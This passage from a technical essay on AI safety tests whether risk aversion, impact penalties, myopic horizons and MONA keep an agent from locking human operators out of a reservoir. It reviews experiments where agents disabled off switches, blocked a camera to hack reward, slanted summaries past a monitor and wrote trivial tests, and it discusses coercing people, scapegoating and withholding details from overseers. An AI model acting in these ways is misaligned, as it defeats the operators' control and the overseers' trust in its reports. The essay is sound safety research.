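1. Benevolent preferences respect stochastic dominance. If option B gives at least as high a chance as A of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level, a benevolent person prefers B.
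2. People who are risk-averse about the difference they make sometimes prefer A.

They support the second premise with a coin toss.

| | Goodness if heads | Goodness if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

When x = 0, A and B both give an even chance of 10 or 20. Any positive x makes B better. But A improves on doing nothing by exactly 10 in either case, while B improves on it by either 0 or 20 + x. An agent averse to risk in that improvement therefore chooses A if x is small enough, which means below about 7.6 with the risk score used for the reservoir.

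The second argument concerns groups:

1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to "strong collective defeat of goodness".
2. Difference-making risk aversion can.

Strong collective defeat occurs when people have the same beliefs about the facts, but every combination of choices that nobody would want to change alone is certain to turn out worse than some other available combination. In the example, Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for sure while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves either none or four. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each, deciding alone, prefers the safe option, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have been certain to save four lives without causing any harm.

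The first premise is easier to dispute. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that benevolent people can also end up with a bad result, for instance because they misjudge what others will do or settle on the wrong meeting place. Greaves and colleagues attribute those results to false beliefs or poor coordination, but Rio and Renzo's to their preferences alone. They also prove that strong collective defeat cannot happen among people who maximise expected utility with the same utility function. But differing degrees of ordinary risk aversion can produce it, so they allow that the definition may need amending and don't claim that the argument is conclusive.

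### Which objections apply to a cautious agent

A designer may not need the agent to be benevolent. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences often want their own lives to be meaningful and mistake this for a wish to improve the world. That criticism hardly applies to reservoir software whose designers want it to focus on its own influence.

Violating stochastic dominance isn't necessarily a defect here either. Suppose a hedge returned 74 in weather where lockout returns 75, and 114 in weather where lockout returns 115. An agent that chose the hedge would violate dominance as measured by its return, which is what the designers want. Such preferences can also be coherent. Koch and Imai report that counterfactual losses satisfy a generalised version of the standard axioms of expected utility, provided the preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did.

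But this design also rejects harmless improvements. *Better difference-making views*, a post on a forum about effective altruism, compares an action and a default that are equally likely to lead to a tornado, but under different conditions. An agent averse to risk in the difference it makes prefers the default even if the action is slightly better. The post argues that this attitude could lead to general inaction, since almost any action might have such chance effects.

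In the reservoir example, suppose a routine bulletin raises the return by 1 and changes which days the operators open the gates, but not how often. The operators' contributions with and without the bulletin are then independent, so the difference has a variance of 3,200 and sending the bulletin scores −63. Locking the operators out scores −37, so an agent that had to choose between the two would lock them out.

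Collective defeat can also occur here, because a company may run many copies of the same agent. Suppose two copies can each take an action that raises the return by 5 on average, but the actions' effects swing by 20 in opposite directions. Each action scores −3, so neither copy acts, and together they miss a guaranteed gain of 10. Greaves and colleagues point out that strong collective defeat cannot occur within a group that is averse to risk in the difference it makes together. A designer could build in this group-level risk aversion by comparing all the copies acting with none of them acting, which seems easier to arrange for software than for donors.

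They also grant that "doing nothing" is a coherent baseline, and note that anyone who denies this already has a reason to reject the attitude. This objection applies fully to the agent, because the choice of default determines whether it returns or keeps control.

### Sorting outcomes and combining penalties

One repair in *Better difference-making views* is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. The agent then compares the worst result of acting with the worst result of the default, the next worst with the next worst, and so on. The bulletin's score rises from −63 to 1, and separate experiments are enough to calculate every score. But the agent still refuses the spillway and the reserve, and lockout's score rises to −21, only one point below the reserve's.

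The post also suggests measuring the difference in both directions, from the default to the action and back, and subtracting one score from the other. If the score penalizes variance, the two penalties cancel and leave twice the average difference, so the agent becomes risk-neutral.

A more promising change, which has no published source, is to keep the ordinary risk score and subtract a second penalty, μ times the variance of the difference from waiting. The scores become:

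- Wait: 60
- Spillway: 63 − 400μ
- Reserve: 80 − 500μ
- Lockout and bypass: 87 − 1,600μ

The agent holds the reserve for any μ between about 0.0064 and 0.04. This behaviour was hard to get from the earlier designs, and getting it here doesn't require anyone to label the operators as human.

But the second penalty limits how much the agent changes and doesn't distinguish hedging from control. Suppose the agent can lock the operators out of half the gates for 2.5, halving their swing. That option scores 81.5 − 400μ, which is higher than the reserve's score for every μ.

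## Adding a penalty for impact on the world

The previous design penalized the agent for changing its own return. A broader penalty applies to changes in the world, or in what the agent could achieve there, relative to a baseline. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the idea with the fable of the brooms and the full cauldron. An agent penalized for its side effects would have a reason to fill the cauldron and then stop.

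For a risk-averse agent, the combined objective is

score(a) = ρ(R_a) − β · I(a)

where ρ is the risk measure, I(a) is the impact of action a, and β is the weight on impact. The first term keeps the agent cautious. The second is meant to make control of people cost more than it gains. Researchers designed the published impact penalties for agents that maximise expected reward, so adding one to a risk measure is an extension of their work.

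### Two ways to measure impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact as a loss of options. They start with how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x, y) = max_π E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent needs under policy π, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The result is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

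I = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, and gave every irreversible action the maximum penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and measure how much an action changes its ability to pursue them:

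I(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator removes the effect of the rewards' arbitrary scale.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains, so their penalties for lockout can differ greatly. Suppose the auxiliary goals at the reservoir are a high water level and a low one. The agent can achieve each goal half the time while the operators work the gates, and always once they are locked out. The AUP penalty for the lockout is (0.5 + 0.5)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The relative reachability penalty for the same two levels is zero, because the agent has lost nothing. If the agent can let the operators back in whenever it likes, it may have lost no other options either.

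### Baselines and interference in gridworlds

The designer also has to choose the baseline. The early papers compare three options: the starting state, inaction (as if the agent had never acted) and stepwise inaction (as if the agent had skipped only its latest action).

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on small grids, averaging 20 runs and tuning β separately for each. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because they could not restore the starting state once the person had eaten it. With either inaction baseline, they left it alone. An agent with no impact penalty also left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty had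 created the incentive to interfere.

In another grid, the agent earns reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Most agents with the inaction baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact kept adding to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. None of the agents with the stepwise baseline did it.

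Turner and colleagues found the same pattern on five grids. Their full method, which uses the stepwise baseline and penalises gains as well as losses, produced the best outcome on all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When they penalised only losses, it disabled its off switch, because staying on reduced none of its abilities and so the penalty did not apply. Krakovna and colleagues also found that agents with the inaction baseline disabled an off switch when the penalty covered only losses, but left it alone when it covered gains too.

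These results support penalising gains, since locking out the operators resembles disabling an off switch. But the worlds were tiny, the planning agents in Turner and colleagues' comparison had perfect models, and the people followed simple fixed rules. None of the agents had a risk measure.

Even the best-performing baseline lets an agent cause lesser damage without penalty when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

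### Interference incentives

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the sushi problem a formal definition. Remove the reward for the task, leaving only the auxiliary reward r_aux that is supposed to discourage side effects. The value of following a policy π from the initial state s₀ is then

W_π(s₀) = E[Σ_t γ^t · r_aux(s_t)]

The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if some policy has a higher value than the baseline policy π′, which usually means doing nothing:

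W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default. If the auxiliary reward alone gives it a reason, the agent may interfere with events unrelated to its task.

Their own auxiliary reward encourages the agent to stay able to complete possible future tasks. In its basic form it fails the test, because some of those tasks might involve food that a person is about to eat, which gives the agent a reason to stop them. The repaired version adds an imaginary second agent that starts from wherever the baseline policy would have led. The first agent gets credit for a future task only when both have completed it, so it can't gain by making a task easier than it would have been by default. In a world without randomness, it can be proved that no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline.

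On the sushi grid, exact versions of the method interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. A neural-network approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. On a harder puzzle, where an ordinary agent caused three side effects per episode, the approximation still caused about one.

The proof doesn't extend to a random world such as the reservoir. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is going to break the vase, and should avoid breaking it if the person is not. The agent therefore needs to know what the person will do this time, and they write that it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

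A risk penalty also fails their test if we treat it as an auxiliary reward, which goes beyond their paper. Waiting earns −40 from the variance penalty alone and lockout earns −8. So even a perfectly designed impact penalty would be working against another term that rewards interference. (The reserve earns −10, so it counts as interference too. The definition doesn't separate hedging from control.)

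### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the impact penalty falls only on lockout and bypass, the two options that remove the operators' effect. With λ = 0.02, they score 87 and the reserve scores 80, so a penalty above 7 makes the agent hold the reserve.

If λ rises to 0.1, the reserve scores 40 and lockout scores 55, so the penalty must exceed 15. In general, it must exceed 5 + 100λ. A penalty of 10 works at the original setting but fails once λ passes 0.05. A designer might raise λ as a safety measure, to make the agent more cautious, but doing so can leave the penalty too small to prevent lockout.

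| Setting | Penalty needed on lockout and bypass |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.02 | more than 7 |
| λ = 0.1 | more than 15 |
| λ = 0.02, every amount doubled | more than 18 |
| CVaR over the worst half | more than 5 |
| CVaR over the worst quarter | more than 15 |

CVaR has the same problem up to a point. Narrowing the tail from the worst half to the worst quarter triples the penalty needed. Narrowing it further changes nothing in this example, because the worst quarter is already a single outcome.

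The penalty needed to deter a lockout also depends on the time horizon. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only on the day the lockout happens, because the lockout then becomes the default. If every day is like the first and the swings are independent, lockout gains 7 points a day over the reserve. Over 30 days, the penalty would have to exceed 210, whereas for an agent that considered only the first day it would have to exceed 7. AUP's auxiliary values also grow with the horizon, but its denominator grows with them, so the scaled penalty may not grow as fast as the gain from lockout.

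The inaction baseline could penalize the agent again every day for as long as the lockout lasts. Krakovna and colleagues prefer it to the stepwise baseline for a related reason. In their example, an agent opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless someone closes the door again. The agent leaves the door open under the stepwise baseline, because an open door soon becomes the default, whereas the inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the door. But under the inaction baseline the agent may also undo things it was supposed to do, as it did with the rescued vase. They suggest preventing this by rewarding the agent for keeping the vase safe instead of for moving it.

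A real impact measure would probably assign some impact to the reserve too, since storing water changes the river. If lockout has an impact of 1 and the spillway has an impact of 0, no value of β makes the agent hold the reserve when the reserve's impact is above about 0.71. At 0.8, for example, the agent locks the operators out when β is below 24 and opens the spillway when β is above 24.

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of these methods, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn about jumps of this kind. Designers can start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but this works only if there is a range of weights at which the agent is both safe and useful. They add that such a range may be unstable, and that designers may not notice when they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. At the other extreme, Turner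 and colleagues found that once the weight exceeded 1, their agents never finished a task by reaching the goal, because doing so ended the episode and every auxiliary opportunity with it, which made the penalty larger than the reward.

A large enough penalty on impact has the advantage that it can stop the agent from locking the operators out of half the gates, which the penalty on the variance of the difference from waiting could not do. Suppose the agent can lock the operators out of any share of the gates, and that the cost, the reduction in the operators' swing and the impact penalty are all proportional to that share. With a penalty of 7 for a full lockout, the agent still locks about 81% of the gates, but any full-lockout penalty above about 8.4 makes the reserve better than every partial lockout.

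### Tests on language-model agents

For years, researchers tested impact penalties mostly on small grids. One reason, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), is that the measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, and agents in open-ended settings can see only part of it. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states.

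Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP by replacing its auxiliary values with any scores that overseers can supply. The main agent proposes several actions and rates them. Overseers, which might be smaller models or simple safety rules, rate the same actions. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is an overseer's rating and a₀ is a conservative fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The overseers don't need to agree about what is good. An action becomes expensive when many of them rate it very differently from the fallback.

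They also let the weight change as the agent works:

β_{t+1} = β_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

After each step, someone records a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1. The weight rises if the loss is above the target α and falls if it is below, at a speed set by η. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. Their proof requires that the agent always takes the fallback when the weight is high enough, and that the fallback is harmless.

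They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that records unethical choices, where it substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Violation rates came close to the targets in both settings.

Automatic adjustment would help with the weight problem at the reservoir, but slowly. Suppose the weight starts at 7, λ is 0.1, η is 1 and the designers accept lockouts on 5% of days. Each day with a lockout counts as a loss of 1 and adds 0.95 to the weight, so the agent locks the operators out on nine days before the weight passes 15. Each day without a lockout then subtracts 0.05 until the agent locks the operators out again. The method is meant to work this way because it controls an average rate.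 It suits errors that people can detect and survive many times. It would work poorly for a lockout that the operators couldn't reverse or that stopped them from reporting the loss.

Other safeguards for language-model agents forbid actions instead of penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each use of a tool only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A fixed penalty might not deter a more risk-averse agent, while a ban would still stop it. But the designers still have to recognise what to ban. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, lets a server label a tool as "destructive", though the label is only advisory. A check for reversibility might allow an agent to lock people out by changing a password, since anyone who knows the new password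 can change it back.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

An agent penalized for every change in the world has a reason to stop other people from causing changes. Researchers call this clinginess, and the agents that removed the sushi are a simple case. Penalizing the agent only for changes it causes itself would remove that reason, but the agent could then escape the penalty by getting other people to make the changes, which is known as scapegoating. A reservoir agent penalized only for its own lockouts could persuade a manager to send the operators home.

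An agent might threaten someone into breaking a vase, or it might move a vase that someone else then decides to break. In both cases the agent acts first and a person does the damage, but only the first is coercion. It is hard to find a rule that separates the two, because that requires judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and impact measures were meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

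Arbital describes a version of the problem without people, in which two AI systems have the same task and each will do all of it if the other does nothing. Each therefore calculates that its own actions make almost no difference. Similarly, if two reservoir agents were both ready to lock the operators out, each could treat the lockout as something that would have happened anyway.

#### Turner's answer

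In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post that proposed AUP, Turner argued that the method avoids the choice between clinginess and scapegoating. He traced the problem to thinking of impact as a set of effects on the world. AUP instead measures changes in what the agent itself can achieve. It assigns no blame for effects, so the agent has no blame to shift to others. Its baseline also moves forward at every step, so whatever people have already done becomes part of the baseline and the agent has no reason to reverse it.

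Turner acknowledged that an agent might still game the penalty. It could delay an impact until after the period it plans for, or take early steps to soften later penalties. It could also reduce the impact of people's reactions by restraining people or concealing its plans from them. In discussion of the method, one participant defended some sensitivity to people's reactions because it makes the agent prefer actions that disrupt people less. Another agreed, but worried about plans that would constrain those reactions in advance.

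His proposed fix, intent verification, penalizes any action in a plan that doesn't make the agent's original goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. The penalty is large enough to rule the action out. An agent asked to make paperclips has no ordinary reason to restrain people who might object, so intent verification should rule out restraining them only to lower its impact penalty.

The test is much less useful for a risk-averse agent. If the test uses the agent's risk score, lockout passes because it raises the score from 60 to 87; making people predictable is part of this agent's goal. If the test uses average return, lockout fails because it lowers the average from 100 to 95. But the spillway, the reserve and the bypass also lower the average and fail, so the agent can only wait. Neither version distinguishes the reserve from lockout, which the designers need the test to do.

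Turner asks in the post whether intent verification is strict enough, and lists AUP's heavy dependence on counterfactuals as a flaw. He does not claim that AUP is ready for use in a very capable system. Naiff and Goel report Stuart Armstrong's objection that AUP discourages an agent from increasing its own abilities but still lets it build an unrestricted second agent that it does not control. They add that the agent could also persuade a person to do what it wants. Scapegoating then becomes possible again, even though AUP does not rely on assigning blame.

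### Applying CVaR to impact itself

So far the agent has been cautious about its return but penalized only for its average impact. A designer might want it to be cautious about impact as well. For example, a plan with a 1% chance of an impact of 500, and otherwise none, has a lower average impact than a plan with a certain impact of 6. An agent penalized for average impact chooses the first plan, while one penalized for impact in the worst 1% of cases chooses the second. We would want the agent to choose the second plan if the rare outcome is a disaster.

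But the impact of a plan often depends on how people respond to it. Suppose holding the reserve has an impact of 2 if the operators accept it and 10 if they reorganise their shifts in protest, and the two responses are equally likely. The agent could first bind the operators to a timetable, which adds an impact of 3 but fixes the later impact at 6.

| | Average impact | Worst-quarter impact |
|---|---|---|
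| Leave the operators free to react | 6 | 10 |
| Impose the timetable first | 9 | 9 |

An agent penalized for average impact leaves the operators alone. An agent penalized for impact in the worst quarter of cases imposes the timetable, because it expects this to lower its penalty from 10 to 9. Raising β only increases the gain from doing so. This second penalty recreates the problem it was meant to solve, because an agent that dislikes variable impact has a reason to make people's reactions predictable.

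This differs from applying a risk measure to differences in return from a default, because impact can vary even when the return does not. It also gives the agent another reason to act as in two of Arbital's examples of what a low-impact agent might do. In one, the agent edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In the other, it builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. Both interventions would be drastic, but they would make later impact easier to predict. Whether the agent chose one would depend on how heavily the measure penalized the intervention itself. A penalty of 5 for the timetable would have been enough to deter the agent.

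A literature search found no published experiment that combined a tail-risk penalty with an impact penalty. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues observed that penalising risk protects the agent from low reward but doesn't protect anything the reward leaves out, and wrote that designers could combine the two kinds of method. Naiff and Goel compare the trade-off between value and impact to the one between return and risk, and suggest borrowing objectives from economics.

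Overman and Bayati's method could accommodate it, since they allow an uncertainty estimate to serve as an overseer. At the reservoir, the variance of the return would be a natural choice. But the penalty would then be the change in variance compared with waiting, which is 1,600 for lockout and bypass and 1,500 for the reserve. No weight on that overseer would make the agent hold the reserve. As the weight rose, the agent would switch directly from locking the operators out, or building the bypass, to waiting.

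## Shortening the agent's time horizon

Controlling people is often an investment, because the agent bears the cost now and collects the benefit for a long time afterwards. Changing the locks takes an afternoon and keeps people out for years. A designer could therefore leave the agent's dislike of variance alone and shorten the period over which it counts results, hoping that control will no longer pay for itself in time. A design in which the agent ignores consequences beyond a short horizon is called myopic. (LCDT is myopic in another sense, since it ignores the agent's influence on other decisions.)

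### When a lasting lockout pays for itself

Suppose the reservoir agent faces the same choice in every period, with new and independent swings each time. This version omits the spillway and the bypass to keep the sums short. The reserve still costs 10 a period, but the lockout now has a one-off cost, C, and is permanent. This extension of the example is also not from a published source.

Variances of independent periods add up, so the risk score for several periods is the sum of their scores. Each period scores 60 if the agent waits, 80 if it holds the reserve and 92 if the operators are already locked out. A lockout therefore scores 0.02 × 1,600 = 32 more per period than waiting, and 12 more than the reserve. Over n periods, it scores 32n − C more than waiting and 12n − C more than the reserve.

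| One-off cost of lockout | Shortest horizon at which it beats waiting | Shortest horizon at which it beats the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 periods | 9 periods |
| 30 | 1 period | 3 periods |
| 10 | 1 period | 1 period |

If locking the operators out costs 100, an agent that counts three periods doesn't do it, because the lockout would save only 96 even compared with waiting. The agent holds the reserve instead. Each period it looks three periods ahead again and makes the same choice, for as long as the reservoir stays in use.

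When lockout costs 30, it beats waiting even within a single period, and a very short-sighted agent avoids it only because the reserve is available. Below 12, the agent chooses lockout however short its horizon. Lockout cost 5 in the original example, so a short horizon would not have prevented it. The design protects the operators only while taking control is expensive, and an agent that already runs the gates may only need to change a password.

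Even a high-cost lockout can be worthwhile at a shorter horizon than the table suggests. If the operators repeat their first decision in every later period, their swings no longer average out, and the variance grows with the square of the horizon. A lockout costing 100 then beats waiting once the horizon reaches two periods, and beats the reserve once it reaches four. The agent may also be able to lock the operators out of only half the gates, at a cost of 50, which halves their swing and saves 24 a period. An agent that counts three periods and has no reserve would refuse the full lockout but accept this one, because it saves 72 over those periods, more than it costs.

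### Agents that count only the present step

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post, describes the extreme case, a time-limited myopic agent that gives no weight to reward after the current step. In the post's test case, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode but reduces its reward by 10 in the next. A time-limited myopic agent should press it. An agent that doesn't is giving up reward now for more reward later, as it would if it behaved well in training in order to pursue something else after deployment. Giving up reward now to secure a lasting lockout is the same kind of trade.

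The post then describes several ways an agent with no concern for the future might still refrain, one of which depends on its decision theory. The agents at successive steps reason alike and know it, so an agent might treat its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if it refrains. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

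The same thing could happen at the reservoir. Suppose a lockout lowers today's score by 5, takes effect tomorrow and lasts one day. An agent that counts only today's score gets no benefit from its own lockout, but it will still order one if it decides before checking the gates and expects yesterday's agent to have made the same choice. Ordering the lockout is then associated with a score of 87, and not ordering it with a score of 80, from the reserve. Each day's agent therefore helps to keep the operators out, although none of them cares about tomorrow.

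Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them will not press it, out of self-interest. In another case, an agent wonders whether its past self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and gives up reward to please that past self.

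Myopia also doesn't limit what the agent wants. An agent whose only goal at each step is to avoid pressing the button is fully myopic, and so is one whose only goal today is to keep today's operators out. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, every sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal.

The post suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent would never cooperate with copies of itself and never be unsure which step it was in. Causal decision theory meets some of these conditions, but an agent using it may have reason to replace itself with one that doesn't. The post also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking, because an agent rewarded one step at a time may still reason across several steps. This distinction matters for the most developed method of this kind.

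### MONA

An agent that cares only about today is of little use for work that takes a month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the agent short-sighted and letting an overseer look ahead on its behalf. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Training has four stages:

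1. The agent acts, and the training program records the whole episode.
2. The program cuts the record into single steps.
3. The overseer's approval for each step is added to that step's immediate reward. It must not depend on what the step actually led to.
4. The program adjusts the agent to make high-scoring steps more likely, without passing any later reward back to an earlier step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier actions with later rewards, which is how an agent learns to make investments. A variant of MONA lets the agent count rewards over the next few steps, much as the reservoir agent counts three periods, and uses approval to account for later effects.

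Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired plan whose steps work only in combination. They use the theory of control incentives described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all of these.

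The theorem covers what training rewards but not what the agent might come to want. In *MONA*, a blog post about the same method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that an agent could reason about its own goals and pick a single action that commits its later selves to them. Training would give it no incentive to do so, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

### Tests on code, loans and a camera

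The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training on the same rewards. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model was asked to rate the tests for correctness, but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked for code to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

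In an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Filan (2025) asked why a short-sighted agent wouldn't write trivial tests anyway, since these are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner thought the rating model probably favoured thorough tests without being told to, and said that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. Some of MONA's success may therefore be due to the rating model's preference for thorough tests.

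In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while cash flow was right 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without nationality was 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor, because it had learned to hint at nationality through how favourable the summary sounded. When the researchers changed the nationality on the application and left everything else alone, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and was unaffected by the change. (The monitor may have mattered little. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the results looked much the same.)

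The third experiment most closely resembles a lockout. On a four-by-four grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per episode. An agent that first spends moves on blocking the camera can push in both boxes. Agents with a short horizon and good approval pushed in one box, while agents with a long horizon blocked the camera. When approval was noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. MONA also trained the behavior out of an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the strategy.

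Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that in the original team's released data for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. The original MONA used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers that had to learn what to approve of. His best run had no hacking either, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and ran most settings once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

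### Rare disasters beyond the horizon

MONA has no risk measure, so these experiments don't show how a risk-averse version would behave. Applying one to the immediate reward is an extension, which the reservoir can illustrate:

score(a) = ρ(r_I) + E[r_A]

The first case is the agent without approval. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the dam wall will fail in the tenth period, causing a loss of 1,000, and that an inspection today would prevent it. The expected loss is 10 and the variance is 9,900. A risk-averse agent that counted all ten periods would pay up to 10 + 198 = 208 for the inspection, and a risk-neutral one would pay up to 10. The agent that counts three periods would pay nothing, however risk-averse it was, so shortening its horizon has made it more reckless than a risk-neutral agent that counts all ten.

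A myopic, variance-averse agent may even prefer to push danger into the future. Heath points out that a trading system judged on risk-adjusted returns can make steady small gains while building up exposure to a rare catastrophe. The agent would prefer such a strategy as long as the catastrophe came after its horizon.

### An overseer who also dislikes variance

Approval can restore the missing caution if the overseer foresees the disaster, but the result also depends on how much weight the overseer gives to variance. If the inspection costs 50, an overseer who counts only average losses credits it with 10, so the agent skips it. An overseer who uses the agent's own risk score credits it with 208, so the agent carries it out.

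The second overseer also has a reason to approve of lockout. Suppose the overseer considers ten periods in all, and the lasting lockout costs 100, as before. Today, the lockout scores 92 − 100 = −8 and the reserve scores 80, so choosing the lockout loses 88. Over the nine later periods, the overseer expects 92 each with the lockout and 80 each without it, a gain of 108. The gain is larger than the loss, so the overseer approves of the lockout, and an agent that counts only the present step locks the operators out.

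Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true value of acting optimally from then on, a MONA agent acts optimally over the whole task. They present this as evidence that short-sighted agents can be capable. The proof also means that accurate approval restores any motives the long-term objective gave the agent, including a motive for control.

An overseer who counts only average return can make the same mistake. If they expect the agent to keep holding the reserve, they forecast an average of 90 a period without a lockout and 100 with one, since the agent would no longer need the reserve. Over nine periods the lockout gets 90 more in approval, just enough to outweigh the 88. If they instead base the forecast on what they would do themselves, and they would simply wait, they forecast 100 either way and the agent holds the reserve. Farquhar and colleagues rank forecasts based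 on the overseer's own plans among the safest and the most restrictive.

### Leaving foresight to people

A defender of MONA can reply that foresight belongs with the overseer, who is a person or answers to one, and who can refuse to approve of a lockout however much variance it removes. The overseer doesn't even need to notice what the lockout is for. If the overseer gives the lockout no more credit for the future than the reserve, the lockout stays 88 points behind the reserve. This is an advantage over ordinary training, where an agent can discover the benefit of a lockout that no person has thought of.

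The reply is weakest when overseers can foresee a good result but not how it comes about. Filan raised this case with Lindner. Overseers who don't foresee the good result give the step no credit, and overseers who foresee both the result and the method reject it, but those who foresee only the result approve it. Lindner agreed that this could happen, for instance if a prediction market supplied the forecasts, but thought it less likely than the other two cases.

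In the loan experiment, the researchers produced something similar by basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. Although the agent was still optimising one step at a time, it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions followed nationality.

Risk aversion probably makes the middle zone larger. A forecast can easily show that returns will become steadier, but finding out why takes more work. Suppose the agent proposes new scheduling software for the gates, and the forecast shows that the operators will no longer cause swings in returns. An overseer who values steadiness will be pleased, and may not find out that the software achieves this by never giving the operators a shift.

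Overseers can reduce risk by approving only of what they fully understand, but they will then lose some good plans. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty learning Move 37, an unexpected move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder. Some precautions against distant disasters may look just as strange when an agent first proposes them.

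### Making the overseer predictable

Approval also makes the overseer a new source of variance for the agent. Suppose a designer applies the risk measure to the whole objective, including approval, and the overseer's approval of the reserve is equally likely to be +30 or −30, independent of the weather and the operators. That adds a variance of 900 and lowers the reserve's score from 80 to 62. If the agent could spend 5 to fix approval at zero, perhaps by leaving doubtful details out of its report, it would score 75. The agent would benefit within the same step, so a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive.

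A risk-neutral MONA agent would gain nothing from this, because the average approval is zero either way. Using the plain average of approval, as in the formula above, removes the risk-averse agent's motive too. Both agents would still have a reason to raise the overseer's opinion of them, a single-step form of reward hacking that MONA isn't designed to prevent.

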